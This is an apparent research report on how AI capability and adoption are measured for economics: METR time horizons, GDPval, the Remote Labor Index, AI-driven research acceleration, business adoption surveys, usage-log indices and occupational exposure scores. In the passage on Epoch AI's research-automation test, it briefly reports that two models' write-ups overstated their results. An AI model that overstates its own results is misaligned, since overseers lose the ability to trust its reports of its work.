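Here t is the time a person needs, H is the 50% horizon and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose an agent completes 80% of half-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. A curve with H at two hours and k at 1 fits these results exactly, and puts the agent's 80% horizon at 30 minutes and its 99% horizon at 73 seconds. An employer who needs near-perfect work would therefore get much less from this agent than its two-hour horizon suggests.

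METR estimated that GPT-5 would succeed half the time on tasks that take people a little over two hours, but its failures were concentrated in certain tasks. It always succeeded on about a third of the tasks of roughly that length, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. An employer who knew which tasks it does reliably could use it profitably despite the 50% average.

These estimates come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), except the last, which is from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

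| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours |
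| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

In March 2026 METR corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, so the January figures for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 are probably a little high. By May it was warning that its tasks could not give reliable estimates above 16 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's next update, came out in November and used much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the longest horizon doubles every 3.6 months, which is tenfold growth in a year. In January, Ajeya Cotra of METR had predicted that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of 2026, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40 hours.

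The growth rate is more reliable than any single horizon. METR (2026) estimated that the choice of tasks alone often makes a horizon uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. METR had also timed people on only five of the 31 tasks in its January set that take eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest. The blog post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how much errors in the human times matter. A systematic error could change horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Changing the tasks had a larger effect, with the estimated doubling time since 2023 falling from 165 days to 131 when METR introduced its January set.

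A steady doubling time for AI's time horizon doesn't mean that AI is improving at a steady rate. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. An economist who used the horizon directly in a growth model would treat the two increases as equal.

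METR also warns that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can do a day's work in any job. The tasks in its tests come with complete instructions and a clear definition of success. A new contractor could do them, but an experienced employee's work depends on knowing the customers, the colleagues and the history of a project. METR has found that AI does much worse when people judge the overall quality of its work than when software grades it.

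### Tests built on paid work

OpenAI introduced GDPval in September 2025 to test AI on the kinds of documents professionals produce. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks from their own work, in 44 occupations across the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. A task might ask for a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Others in the same occupation compare the AI's work with a professional's without knowing which is which. The main score is the share of comparisons the AI wins or ties. Claude Opus 4.1 had the best score at launch, 47.6%, and in March 2026 OpenAI reported 83% for GPT-5.4.

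About five weeks after GDPval, the data company Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, released the Remote Labor Index. It contains 240 projects collected from freelancers, along with their finished work, in fields such as architecture, animation, game development and data analysis. Half the projects had taken a person more than 11 hours. Evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent at launch succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. That score is over a year old and much too low for today's models, but the two tests' launch results are still worth comparing because they cover AI systems of the same generation.

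One explanation for the gap is that a freelance project has many parts, and a client needs all of them. An agent with a 50% chance of getting each part right would complete a five-part project about 3% of the time (0.5 to the power of 5, if the failures are independent). With an 85% chance on each part, it would complete the project 44% of the time. Scores on whole projects could therefore stay very low for a long time and then rise quite suddenly, even if the AI improves smoothly at the parts. The two tests also cover different skills, since much of the freelance work involves video, sound or 3D models.

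GDPval and the Remote Labor Index are relevant to different economic questions. An accountant who asks AI for a first draft and then corrects it can benefit from a model that would fail most complete projects, so GDPval is the better guide to how AI might complement workers. A client deciding whether to hire a freelancer at all needs to know whether AI can complete the whole project, which the Remote Labor Index measures. Neither test includes conversations in which a client changes the brief halfway through.

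Companies can also track how often agents succeed at the company's own work. According to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), OpenAI found that agents completed 46% of its research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs finished models. These results suggest a 50% horizon of a few hours for OpenAI's research, compared with about 40 hours on METR's tests.

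*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) found a larger gap at the 80% success rate. Naam compared OpenAI's and Google's internal data with estimates of how the same models would do on METR's tests. The estimated test horizons were 33 times as long as the horizon in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as the horizon in Google's. These ratios are rough because Naam inferred the test horizons from the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

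Naam addresses the objection that real work also includes requests nobody could fulfil. If 15% of requests were impossible, the agent in the earlier example would have to succeed at 94% of the possible ones to succeed at 80% overall, and its 80% horizon would fall from 30 minutes to 7.5. Impossible requests could account for a good part of a 33-fold gap, though probably not all of it. Naam's conclusion that real work is much harder than the tests fits METR's own warnings. His further claim that progress in real work is much slower depends on only a few months of data, from June to October.

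### What happens when AI reaches the top of a test

A test is saturated when the best systems score so close to the maximum that it can no longer tell them apart. FrontierMath is a set of hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, and Tier 4 is its hardest level. The best score was about 5% when Epoch launched Tier 4 in July 2025. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, as QbitAI reported that month in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

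As a long-run indicator, Tier 4 would show almost its entire rise within 14 months, then a flat line even if AI kept improving. A later model that was ten times better at mathematics could score at most 2.4 points higher.

Scores recorded before a test saturates still have some value. According to OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, the model had already helped to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics, so the rise in test scores coincided with better results in actual research. But mathematical research is a tiny part of GDP, and a score in mathematics is a poor guide even to other technical work. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the Epoch Capabilities Index but trails it by 164 to 167 on the software version.

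Test designers can extend a series by adding harder tasks and running some of the same models on both the old and new sets. Statistical agencies use a similar overlap when they replace a discontinued product in a price index. The Epoch Capabilities Index relies on harder tests as models approach the top scores on easier ones. The index can therefore keep tracking progress, but its points have no natural unit. A rise from 162 to 166 indicates a better model, but not whether that model is worth 1% or 50% more to an employer.

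### AI's share of AI research

Forecasts of very fast growth depend heavily on AI improving itself, so several companies have tried to measure how much of their research AI does. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and the share would be inflated if they exaggerated Claude's role. The figure also depends on what counts as leading.

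The same share of work done by Claude can correspond to different gains in research speed. If Claude took over 26% of what the researchers used to do, and they spent the time they saved on the remaining 74%, research would go about 35% faster (1 ÷ 0.74 = 1.35). The gain would be smaller if Claude mainly ran extra experiments that people would otherwise not have thought worth running, and larger if Claude also helped with the work that people led.

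METR tried to measure the speed directly in an eleven-week investigation at Anthropic, during which its staff interviewed employees and examined internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Including models from all developers reduced the main estimate from 1.9 to 1.4.

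Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers. Wording matters too. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version of the same report.

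Cotra (2026), who did not work on the assessment, thinks in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a doubling in the pace of progress implies a far larger speed-up in researchers' work. Progress comes from more computing power for training as well as better algorithms, so she reasons that algorithms must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast as before. Researchers also need computing power for experiments, and if labour and experiments matter equally, their work has to speed up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. She raises the estimate to about ten times because the remaining ideas get harder to find. Anthropic employees informally report a factor of about 12, but people often misjudge their own productivity. The tenfold figure also depends on METR's estimate and would be much smaller if progress had sped up only 1.3 times.

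In October 2026, Epoch AI reported on a harder task in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* It asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models, which already knew of the method, did better but did not fully solve the task.

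These results are compatible if AI is much better at carrying out research than at deciding what to try. METR's November update supports this explanation. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kahn's *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026) reports that agents at OpenAI do three days' work for every day that human researchers do. Yet OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) cautions that overall progress will probably not keep pace with the growth in code and experiments. Economists can therefore learn more from repeatedly testing whether agents can make discoveries that people have made but not yet published than from measuring how much research agents carry out.

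### Measuring how well copies of AI work together

Nearly all these tests examine one AI agent at a time, but companies produce most things with teams. In *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), Imas, Koh and Legg of Google DeepMind argue that this omission helps explain why large gains in capability have had little economic effect so far. They distinguish competence, or skill at particular tasks, from coordination, which determines how output per worker changes as a team grows.

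In one illustrative economy, coordinators do worse than coders and writers on any individual test. A coordinator would earn 0.70 working alone but earns 2.41 in a firm, because the coordinator makes everyone else more productive. Testing workers individually would therefore miss most of the coordinators' value.

The number of workers at which output per worker peaks is:

best team size = 1.75 ÷ (1 − coordination) − 1

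Competence does not appear in this equation. Better coders raise output at every size but don't change the best size, while better coordination can change it enormously:

| Average coordination | Best team size |
|---|---|
| 0.75 | 6 |
| 0.90 | 16 or 17 |
| 0.97 | 57 |
| 0.99 | 174 |
| 1 or more | No limit |

The figure of 1.75 is an assumption, and Imas and colleagues call the equation a little "ad hoc". Whether the figure is above 1 matters more than its exact value, because above 1 every additional copy of an AI makes the others more productive, so in a large enough market one giant AI firm can undercut everybody else.

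Researchers could estimate coordination by giving the same supply of large projects to 100 copies of an AI system, then to 1,000, and counting the work that clients would accept. In the economic model, the total output of large teams grows roughly in proportion to the number of copies raised to the power of coordination. Coordination is 0.9 if ten times as many copies produce 7.9 times as much, and about 1.04 if they produce 11 times as much. Present systems seem to be below the threshold. Imas and colleagues cite studies in which teams of AI agents failed at between 41% and 87% of tasks, and in which adding agents produced about half the gain of letting one agent reason for longer.

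The model also gives a reason to doubt that smooth progress on tests will bring smooth economic change. In one simulation, Imas and colleagues gradually raise AI's coordination from 0.80 to 1.04 while keeping its competence fixed. All twelve human specialists have jobs until coordination reaches about 0.85, when firms that use only AI become cheaper than firms that use only people and all twelve lose their jobs at once. Real labour markets would adjust less abruptly, because firms differ and workers can accept lower pay for a while. But an economist who saw no job losses below 0.85 could wrongly conclude that coordination has no effect on employment.

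Sarma and colleagues recommend several more conventional improvements. They note that leading tests often saturate within two years and that test questions leak into AI training data. They therefore want funders to help organisations outside the AI companies keep questions secret, replace them regularly and track performance on real tasks. They also want forecasters to combine several imperfect indicators and update them often, because annual assessments would be too slow if AI became transformative in the late 2020s.

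They suggest that planners reconsider their assumptions once AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own, or once it substantially automates more than half of AI research. Planners would have to specify the test as well as the threshold. If the horizon on METR's tests is now one work week and keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will reach three weeks in about six months. On the real tasks at OpenAI, it would take far longer. The figure for AI research also depends on how it is measured, since Anthropic's 26% relies on its own models' ratings.

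### Linking scores to later economic change

A longer time horizon matters to an employer only if it changes what work the employer can safely give to AI. The average customer service chat in the Alibaba trial lasted about eight and a half minutes, so an AI agent doing this work doesn't need to handle week-long tasks, but a longer horizon might make it more reliable. If the earlier curve applied to customer service, and a person needed eight and a half minutes for each query, an agent with a two-hour horizon would fail at nearly 7% of queries and one with a 40-hour horizon at about 0.4%. The company might have to check every reply from the first agent but only a sample from the second.

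Companies could test whether capability scores predict productivity whenever they upgrade their AI model. A firm could give the new model to a randomly chosen half of its support staff while the rest kept the old one. Suppose the new model scores 20 points higher on a test and the staff who use it resolve 4% more queries. If other firms and occupations showed a similar gain of about 0.2% per point, economists could use test scores to predict the effect of the next upgrade. If the relationship changed completely from one occupation to another, they would need a separate test for each.

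Such trials would cover productivity within firms but not prices, hiring or wages across the economy. To study those, researchers could publish AI's scores on the tasks of several dozen occupations now, along with the cost of having AI do them, and predict where spending, hours and hiring will change most over the next three years. Publishing the predictions first would stop anyone from choosing the most favourable test afterwards. The scores would also have to predict these changes better than simpler information, such as an occupation's past growth or its existing score for exposure to AI.

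A failed prediction might only mean that employers had not started using the AI. If they had, and the occupations where scores rose most still changed no more than the others, capability tests would be a poor leading indicator of economic change, even if they measured AI accurately.

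## How far firms and workers have adopted AI

More capable AI can change a workplace only if someone there uses it, so economists also need to know how many firms and workers do. According to the American Economic Association, 4.8% of US businesses used AI in 2021, compared with 44.2% of those with at least 25,000 employees. Both figures come from the Annual Business Survey and predate ChatGPT.

By the second quarter of 2026, just over 21% of all businesses used AI, according to a Bureau of Economic Analysis working paper that TechInformed (2026) summarised. This figure comes from the fortnightly Business Trends and Outlook Survey. Adoption has clearly grown a lot since 2021, but comparing the two figures doesn't reveal how much, because the Census Bureau asked different questions in the two surveys, and a small change in wording can alter the reported share more than a year of actual adoption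 does.

### How new wording moved the official rate

Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked businesses in the Business Trends and Outlook Survey whether they had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services". The bureau then began asking about use "in any of its business functions". A plumbing company that used a chatbot to write its advertisements could truthfully answer no to the old question but would have to answer yes to the new one.

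Growth figures from Allen imply that about 9.6% of businesses were using AI in September 2025 under the old wording of the question. The Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, put the rate at 17.3% in November under the new wording. The old rate had risen by only 3.9 percentage points in a year, so the new wording must have caused most of this jump of nearly eight points. The rate more than doubled in manufacturing, from about 5% to 12%, and rose by roughly half in professional services, from 23% to 33%. Factories presumably use AI more in their offices than on their production lines.

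Figures since November 2025 are comparable with one another. In the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), the AI use rate stays between 17% and 20% from mid-December to early May.

Businesses have also become better at predicting their own use of AI. In late 2023 they expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter within six months, but it grew by 14%. In the last quarter of 2025, just over 20% expected to be using AI six months later, and 21% were. The reasons early adopters gave for using AI are weaker evidence than firms' plans to use it, because those reasons did not reliably match what later happened in their industries.

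### The share of firms and the share of workers

Big firms use AI more than small ones and employ far more people, so the share of firms using AI is usually much lower than the share of workers employed at such firms. Imagine an economy with 100 firms:

| | Firms | Workers per firm | Firms using AI | Workers at firms using AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 95 | 10 | 15 | 150 |
| Large | 5 | 500 | 3 | 1,500 |
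| Total | 100 | 3,450 workers in all | 18 | 1,650 |

Here 18% of firms use AI, but those firms employ 48% of workers (1,650 ÷ 3,450). If half of their workers use AI themselves, 24% of all workers do.

In Allen's figures, 95% of American firms have fewer than 50 employees and account for just over a quarter of jobs, while the 0.9% with at least 250 employees account for 56%. Allen thinks firm size probably explains much of the gap between the Census Bureau's estimate that 18% of firms used AI in late 2025 and a survey of executives in which 78% of workers had employers that used it.

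Later evidence suggests that firm size explains less than half of the gap. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) weighted the Census Bureau's survey answers by employment, which raised the rate only from 18% to 32%. Other factors must account for most of the remaining 46 points. Executives may know more about their firms than the people who fill in Census forms, about a tenth of whom answer "do not know". Executives may also feel pressure to report that they use AI. And people answering the Census Bureau may still think it is asking only about substantial use, as it originally did.

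Payment records don't depend on respondents' memories or on the wording of survey questions. According to TechInformed (2026), Ramp, which provides corporate cards and bill payment, found that 56% of its business customers paid for AI in July 2026. But Ramp's customers may well be keener on new software than other businesses are. A month earlier, Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* (2026) had described the share of businesses using AI as "rapidly approaching 100%", which the 56% figure hardly supports.

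### What counts as using AI

At the American Economic Association's session in January 2025, economists worried that all businesses might soon say they use AI. Survey answers would then not distinguish a firm that had rebuilt its operations around AI from one whose staff sometimes read an AI-written answer at the top of a search page. The economists wanted surveys to separate such incidental use from deliberate use. The old Census wording separated them quite well, but it could miss the automation of important work such as customer service or hiring.

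They also wanted to know whether a firm builds its AI or buys it. The company with 200 customer-support workers could write its own AI agent, hire consultants to set one up, or buy helpdesk software that includes one. Only the first option is likely to require hiring AI engineers, so a researcher who measured adoption from job advertisements would miss the other two. Babina (2026) warns in *Understanding Firms' AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact* that such differences in what datasets measure can lead researchers to different conclusions about AI's effects.

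Firms seem to buy AI much more often than they build it. According to RIETI, a Japanese research institute, subscriptions, services and training made up 65% of AI spending at smaller firms and 54% at firms with more than 500 employees. A firm that rents AI can start and cancel quickly. The distinction between buying and building is also becoming less clear, because some software now lets a customer build its own agent with little programming.

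Workers can adopt AI without their employer. Bonney and colleagues found that employees used AI for work tasks in 23% of firms, while 18% of firms used it in a business function. Workers were therefore using AI in at least 5% of firms that were not using it themselves. Some firms also use AI when their workers do not, for example to automate invoices.

Finally, the economists wanted to know how deeply firms use AI, because they had seen businesses adopt the internet widely but shallowly at first. By the end of 2000, 89% of American businesses with 100 or more employees used the internet for basic purposes such as email, but only 13% had more advanced uses such as selling online. A yes-or-no question about internet use would have made adoption look nearly complete before most of the changes to business had happened.

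Most firms that use AI still use it in only a few parts of their business. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* draws on extra Census questions answered by about 117,000 businesses. Of those using AI, 57% used it in three or fewer business functions. The most common were sales and marketing (52%), strategy and business development (45%) and IT (41%), while production and distribution were among the least common. Where workers used generative AI, the most common use was writing or editing (85%), followed by searching for information and analysing documents. Two-thirds of the firms using AI said it only helped people with their tasks, and 2% said it had reduced employment.

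According to Allen, 41% of workers said they used generative AI for work in late 2025, but fewer than a third of those users had used it every day in the previous week.

The size of any effect depends more on how many hours workers use AI than on how many workers use it. Suppose 40% of workers use AI for two hours of a 40-hour week and it saves them a quarter of that time. The economy saves 0.5% of its working hours (0.4 × 0.5 ÷ 40). The saving would rise to 1.25% if every worker used AI for two hours, and to 5% if the original 40% used it for 20 hours.

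### Turning chat logs into economic data

The Anthropic Economic Index is the best-known attempt to turn an AI company's usage records into economic data. It draws on conversations with Claude and on API traffic, which consists of requests that other software sends to the model.

Suppose a support worker pastes in a complaint about a late parcel and asks Claude to write a reply. Anthropic (2026) describes a system that, if it samples this conversation, removes identifying details and has Claude answer set questions about the transcript, such as whether the conversation was for work, study or personal use. The system also matches the request to the most similar task in O*NET, the Labor Department's database, and to the occupation that usually does that task, which in this case is customer service. Wage data for that occupation show roughly what people earn for such work.

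The system also classifies how the user worked with Claude. A conversation counts as automation if Claude does the task with little input from the user, and as augmentation if the user contributes more. In Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026), automation includes both single instructions, such as "translate this document", and requests followed by small corrections. Anthropic used to sample one week for each report, but now samples every day.

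In the September 2025 edition, Anthropic classified 77% of businesses' API use as automation, compared with about half of use on the Claude website. Use has also spread to more kinds of work. The ten most common tasks fell from 24% of conversations on the website in November 2025 to 19% in February 2026, The Decoder (2026) reported.

The automation figure is easy to misread. In the June report, the typical blog post took 13 rounds of conversation in Anthropic's chat products but a single instruction in Claude Code, its coding agent. If writers switched from chat to Claude Code, automation would appear to rise even though they published the same posts. An automated conversation also doesn't mean that a worker has lost any work. A support worker, for example, may still check the reply and send it.

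The index also assigns occupations by the task in each conversation, not by the user's job. For example, it counts a manager's request for a spreadsheet formula under another occupation. When Anthropic surveyed about 9,700 users, 23% worked in management, but only 4% of conversations matched management tasks. The index is therefore a better guide to what people ask AI to do than to who is using it.

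*How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) links accounts for ChatGPT Enterprise, the version OpenAI sells to large organisations, to users' job titles and to the finances of public companies. It covers more than 17 million messages from 1,764 organisations, six months after each adopted the product. Early-career workers sent eight or nine more messages a week than the average user at the same firm, while executives sent fewer.

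The study also separates growth in the number of customers from growth in how much each one uses. Total output, measured in tokens, grew sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. Among firms that were already customers in June, it grew fourfold. If the starting level is 100, these firms added 300 of the 600 new units, so a survey that counted only adopters would have missed half the growth.

Microsoft has similar data from Copilot, the assistant in its office software. Chatterji and colleagues cite a study by Counts and others that uses these records to compare tasks across occupations and industries. Each company's data have different gaps:

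| Company | What it records | What its records miss |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Conversations with Claude and API traffic sent directly to Anthropic | Rivals' products, Claude use through other companies' platforms, and most users' actual jobs |
| OpenAI (Enterprise study) | Messages in company accounts, with many users' job titles | Rivals' products, personal accounts, API use, and the number of employees in each role |
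| Microsoft | Use of Copilot in Microsoft's office software | Other AI tools and work done outside that software |

At the average firm, managers and directors made up 24% of weekly users, but OpenAI doesn't know what share of the staff they made up. Its data therefore can't show whether they were more or less likely than other employees to use the tool. People who never use the tool don't appear in any of these datasets, so economists still need surveys to count them.

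### How unequal use is

At a workshop in May 2026, OpenAI's economists reported that firms at the 95th percentile used about six times as many tokens as the median firm, according to the Technology Policy Institute's *BLS Data, School Phone Bans, and AI’s Effects on Labor Markets* (2026). For Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the ratio was sixteen.

Other figures from OpenAI measure different things. OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI* (2025) gives a ratio of six, but it compares the messages that individual workers send, not the tokens that firms use. Developments Today's *Enterprise AI may be entering a new phase of inequality* (2026) gives 3.5 for firms at the 95th percentile, measured per worker. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* (2026) gives the newest ratio, 8.3, which compares tokens per active user at the top tenth of firms with those at the middle tenth in June 2026. Only this ratio has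 a comparable figure from earlier in the same year, 2.6 in January.

That very fast increase probably overstates how far the leading firms have pulled ahead in useful work. Agents produce many more tokens than chatbots because they work through long tasks step by step. By June, Codex accounted for 64% of the tokens that business customers generated with Codex and ChatGPT. A firm that moved its programmers from chat to agents could generate many times more tokens without a proportional rise in output. OpenAI itself calls tokens an imperfect measure of business value, since a short answer can be worth more than a long one.

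Chatterji and colleagues found that larger public companies were more likely to buy ChatGPT Enterprise, but among companies that bought it, the larger ones used it less per employee.

Spending is also unequal. In *How Much Are Firms Spending on AI*, Barrero, Bloom and colleagues (2026) asked senior executives in March 2026 about their firms' spending on AI software, hardware, training and support. On average, firms spent $1,358 per employee in 2025 and expected to spend $2,068 in 2026. But over half expected to spend $200 or less, while the top tenth planned to spend at least $2,800. The average depends on a few firms, and would have been $3,108 if the researchers had not limited the influence of extreme answers.

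In Ramp's payment data, the median customer spends $11.38 per employee a month on AI, or about $137 a year, which fits the executives' answers. The top 1% spend $7,449 per employee a month, less than half of a typical engineer's monthly salary.

### Whether shallow use will lead to large effects

Many firms use AI a little, and a few use it a lot. This pattern could be an early stage of a large change, or it could be how most firms will go on using AI. The Federal Reserve (2026) describes a sequence often associated with technologies with many uses: capability improves and costs fall, then adoption and investment become broad, and only later do productivity and jobs change. If AI follows this sequence, small effects now are weak evidence of how large later effects will be.

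American factories provide some evidence for such a delay. Using data for 2017 and 2021, *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (2025) found that AI reduced manufacturers' productivity and profits at first, with gains coming later. But the early losses came from changing core production processes, which a company that has only bought chatbot subscriptions has not begun to do. The study therefore gives such a company little reason to expect the later gains.

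At the May workshop, Zillow, the property website, used the phrase "pilot purgatory" for companies that keep running AI trials without getting measurable productivity gains. In interviews for Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), people at 58 companies that use Claude said the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles and workplaces. Anthropic's customers are not a neutral sample, but their answers fit the Census results. Bonney and colleagues found that firms using AI in more functions, and investing more in it, performed better commercially and were also more likely to report job cuts. Workers' use of AI for individual tasks had no significant link to job cuts once the researchers accounted for the number of functions and the level of investment. These are correlations, and successful firms may have more money to spend on AI, but the results suggest that the number of chatbot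 users is a poor guide to what will happen to jobs.

AI spending as a share of payroll would be a better measure of whether shallow use is becoming deep. It covers every supplier, allows comparisons between large and small firms, and relates spending on AI to spending on workers. If pay averages $80,000 a year, roughly the US figure, the executives' average of $2,068 per employee is 2.6% of payroll, and a firm that spends $200 per employee spends 0.25%.

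The ratio of a firm's AI spending to its payroll can be a misleading measure of how much AI it uses, because token prices and payroll also change. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) reports that the price of a million tokens fell 41%, from $1.15 in March to $0.68. A firm would have had to use 69% more tokens to spend the same amount, so economists need to track the quantity of use as well as spending. The ratio can also rise when a firm buys no more AI. If a company with a payroll of $8 million spends $160,000 on AI, its ratio is 2%. If it then loses a big customer and cuts its payroll to $6.4 million, the same AI spending gives a ratio of 2.5%.

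The median would be more informative than the average, because a few enthusiastic firms can raise the average. Barrero and colleagues could repeat their question every year and also ask about payroll. If today's light users were spending around 3.5% of payroll by 2029, the share the top tenth spend now under the same assumption about pay, their light use would have been an early stage. Researchers could then check whether output and staffing had changed more at these firms than at similar firms that remained light users. If the median stayed near 0.25% of payroll while AI kept improving and tokens per employee hardly grew, wide adoption would have been a poor predictor of large effects.

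Even this series could fail to show the change. In the model of Imas and colleagues, firms made up entirely of AI can undercut firms that employ people, so spending at existing companies might stay low until new competitors took their customers. Several economists at the May workshop thought the formation of new businesses might be a better sign of AI's effect on productivity than headline employment figures. Economists would need to follow it alongside spending at established firms.

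## Whether AI is already reducing employment

Only 2% of the American firms that use AI told the Census Bureau that it had reduced their employment. But managers can count the people they laid off more easily than the jobs they never advertised, so researchers also look for an effect in employment records. Because those records rarely show who uses AI, most studies sort occupations by their exposure to it and compare how employment has changed in the most and least exposed ones.

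### How researchers score exposure

*AI Exposure* (Slok, 2026) compares five exposure scores. Two are based on records of how people use Claude and Microsoft's Copilot. Slok classes the other three, which come from experts, ChatGPT and job postings, as theoretical. These three are systematically higher because they don't account for whether anyone has adopted AI or would find it worth the cost. Calling job postings theoretical is a little odd, since an employer who asks for AI skills probably intends to use AI.

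Tax preparers are among the workers for whom the scores differ most. Suppose their job consists of ten equally important tasks. In a widely used scheme by Eloundou and colleagues, a task gets 1 point if a chatbot alone could at least halve the time it takes, half a point if the chatbot would need extra software to do so, and no points otherwise. Both experts and GPT-4 have rated tasks this way. Anthropic (2026) combines such ratings with its own usage data, giving more weight to tasks people hand over to Claude than to those they work on with it. In the simplified version of Anthropic's measure used here, a task handed over gets 1 point and a shared task gets half a point. All the ratings in this example are imaginary.

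| Task | Experts | AI model | Claude records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up a tax rule | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Explain the rule to a client by email | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Draft a letter to the tax office | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Summarise a client's records | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Check a return for errors | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Work out the tax due | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Fill in the forms | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| File the return electronically | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
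| Interview the client | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Collect signatures and payment | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Exposure** | **55%** | **65%** | **20%** |

The experts' score alone could range from 40% to 70%, depending on how much credit they give to tasks that need extra software. The low score from Claude's records might mean that tax preparers hardly use AI, or that they use ChatGPT or the AI in their tax software instead.

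These differences matter less in a study of several hundred occupations, where errors about single jobs partly cancel out, than in a decision about who qualifies for help. The think tank EIG (2025) studied AI and jobs using five measures of exposure and got consistent results. This agreement is only partly reassuring, because most exposure scores pick out educated office work. Anything else that hurts people in those jobs will look like an effect of AI under all of those scores.

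### The official exposure categories

In August 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) published its own classification of 831 occupations, to accompany its employment projections for 2025 to 2035. BLS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* combines five outside sources, three theoretical and two based on use of Claude and Copilot. It makes no use of job postings. The method has three steps:

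1. BLS ranks every occupation within each source. A rank of 0.8 means that 80% of occupations have a lower score.
2. It takes the median of the three theoretical ranks, and separately the median of the two ranks based on use.
3. A clustering algorithm puts occupations with similar pairs of medians into one of four categories: low, moderate, high or very high.

If tax preparers had theoretical ranks of 0.95, 0.9 and 0.7, their theoretical median would be 0.9. If they ranked 0.2 in Claude's records and 0.8 in Copilot's, their median for use would be 0.5, the same as for an occupation that ranked 0.5 in both. The category therefore hides the kind of disagreement Slok found.

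The categories are also purely relative because they are based on ranks, so no occupation would change category if AI became able to do twice as much of every job. The theoretical sources are based on AI no better than what existed in mid-2023, and one of them relies on survey respondents from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, to judge whether AI is relevant to workplace abilities. For 75 occupations, at least one source had no score, so BLS estimated it.

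BLS warns that an exposure category doesn't distinguish AI that replaces people from AI that helps them, and is not a forecast of employment, wages or adoption. Software developers, for example, are among the most exposed workers by most measures, but BLS expects employment in computer and mathematical occupations to grow 7% by 2035, compared with nearly 4% for all occupations, TechInformed reported.

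### The Canaries studies

The best-known evidence of an effect on jobs comes from the records of ADP, which runs payrolls for firms employing over 26 million Americans. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2025) followed the same firms from month to month, sorted their workers by age and occupation, and divided the occupations into fifths by exposure to AI. Between the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and July 2025, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations fell 13% relative to those in the least exposed, while older workers showed no such decline.

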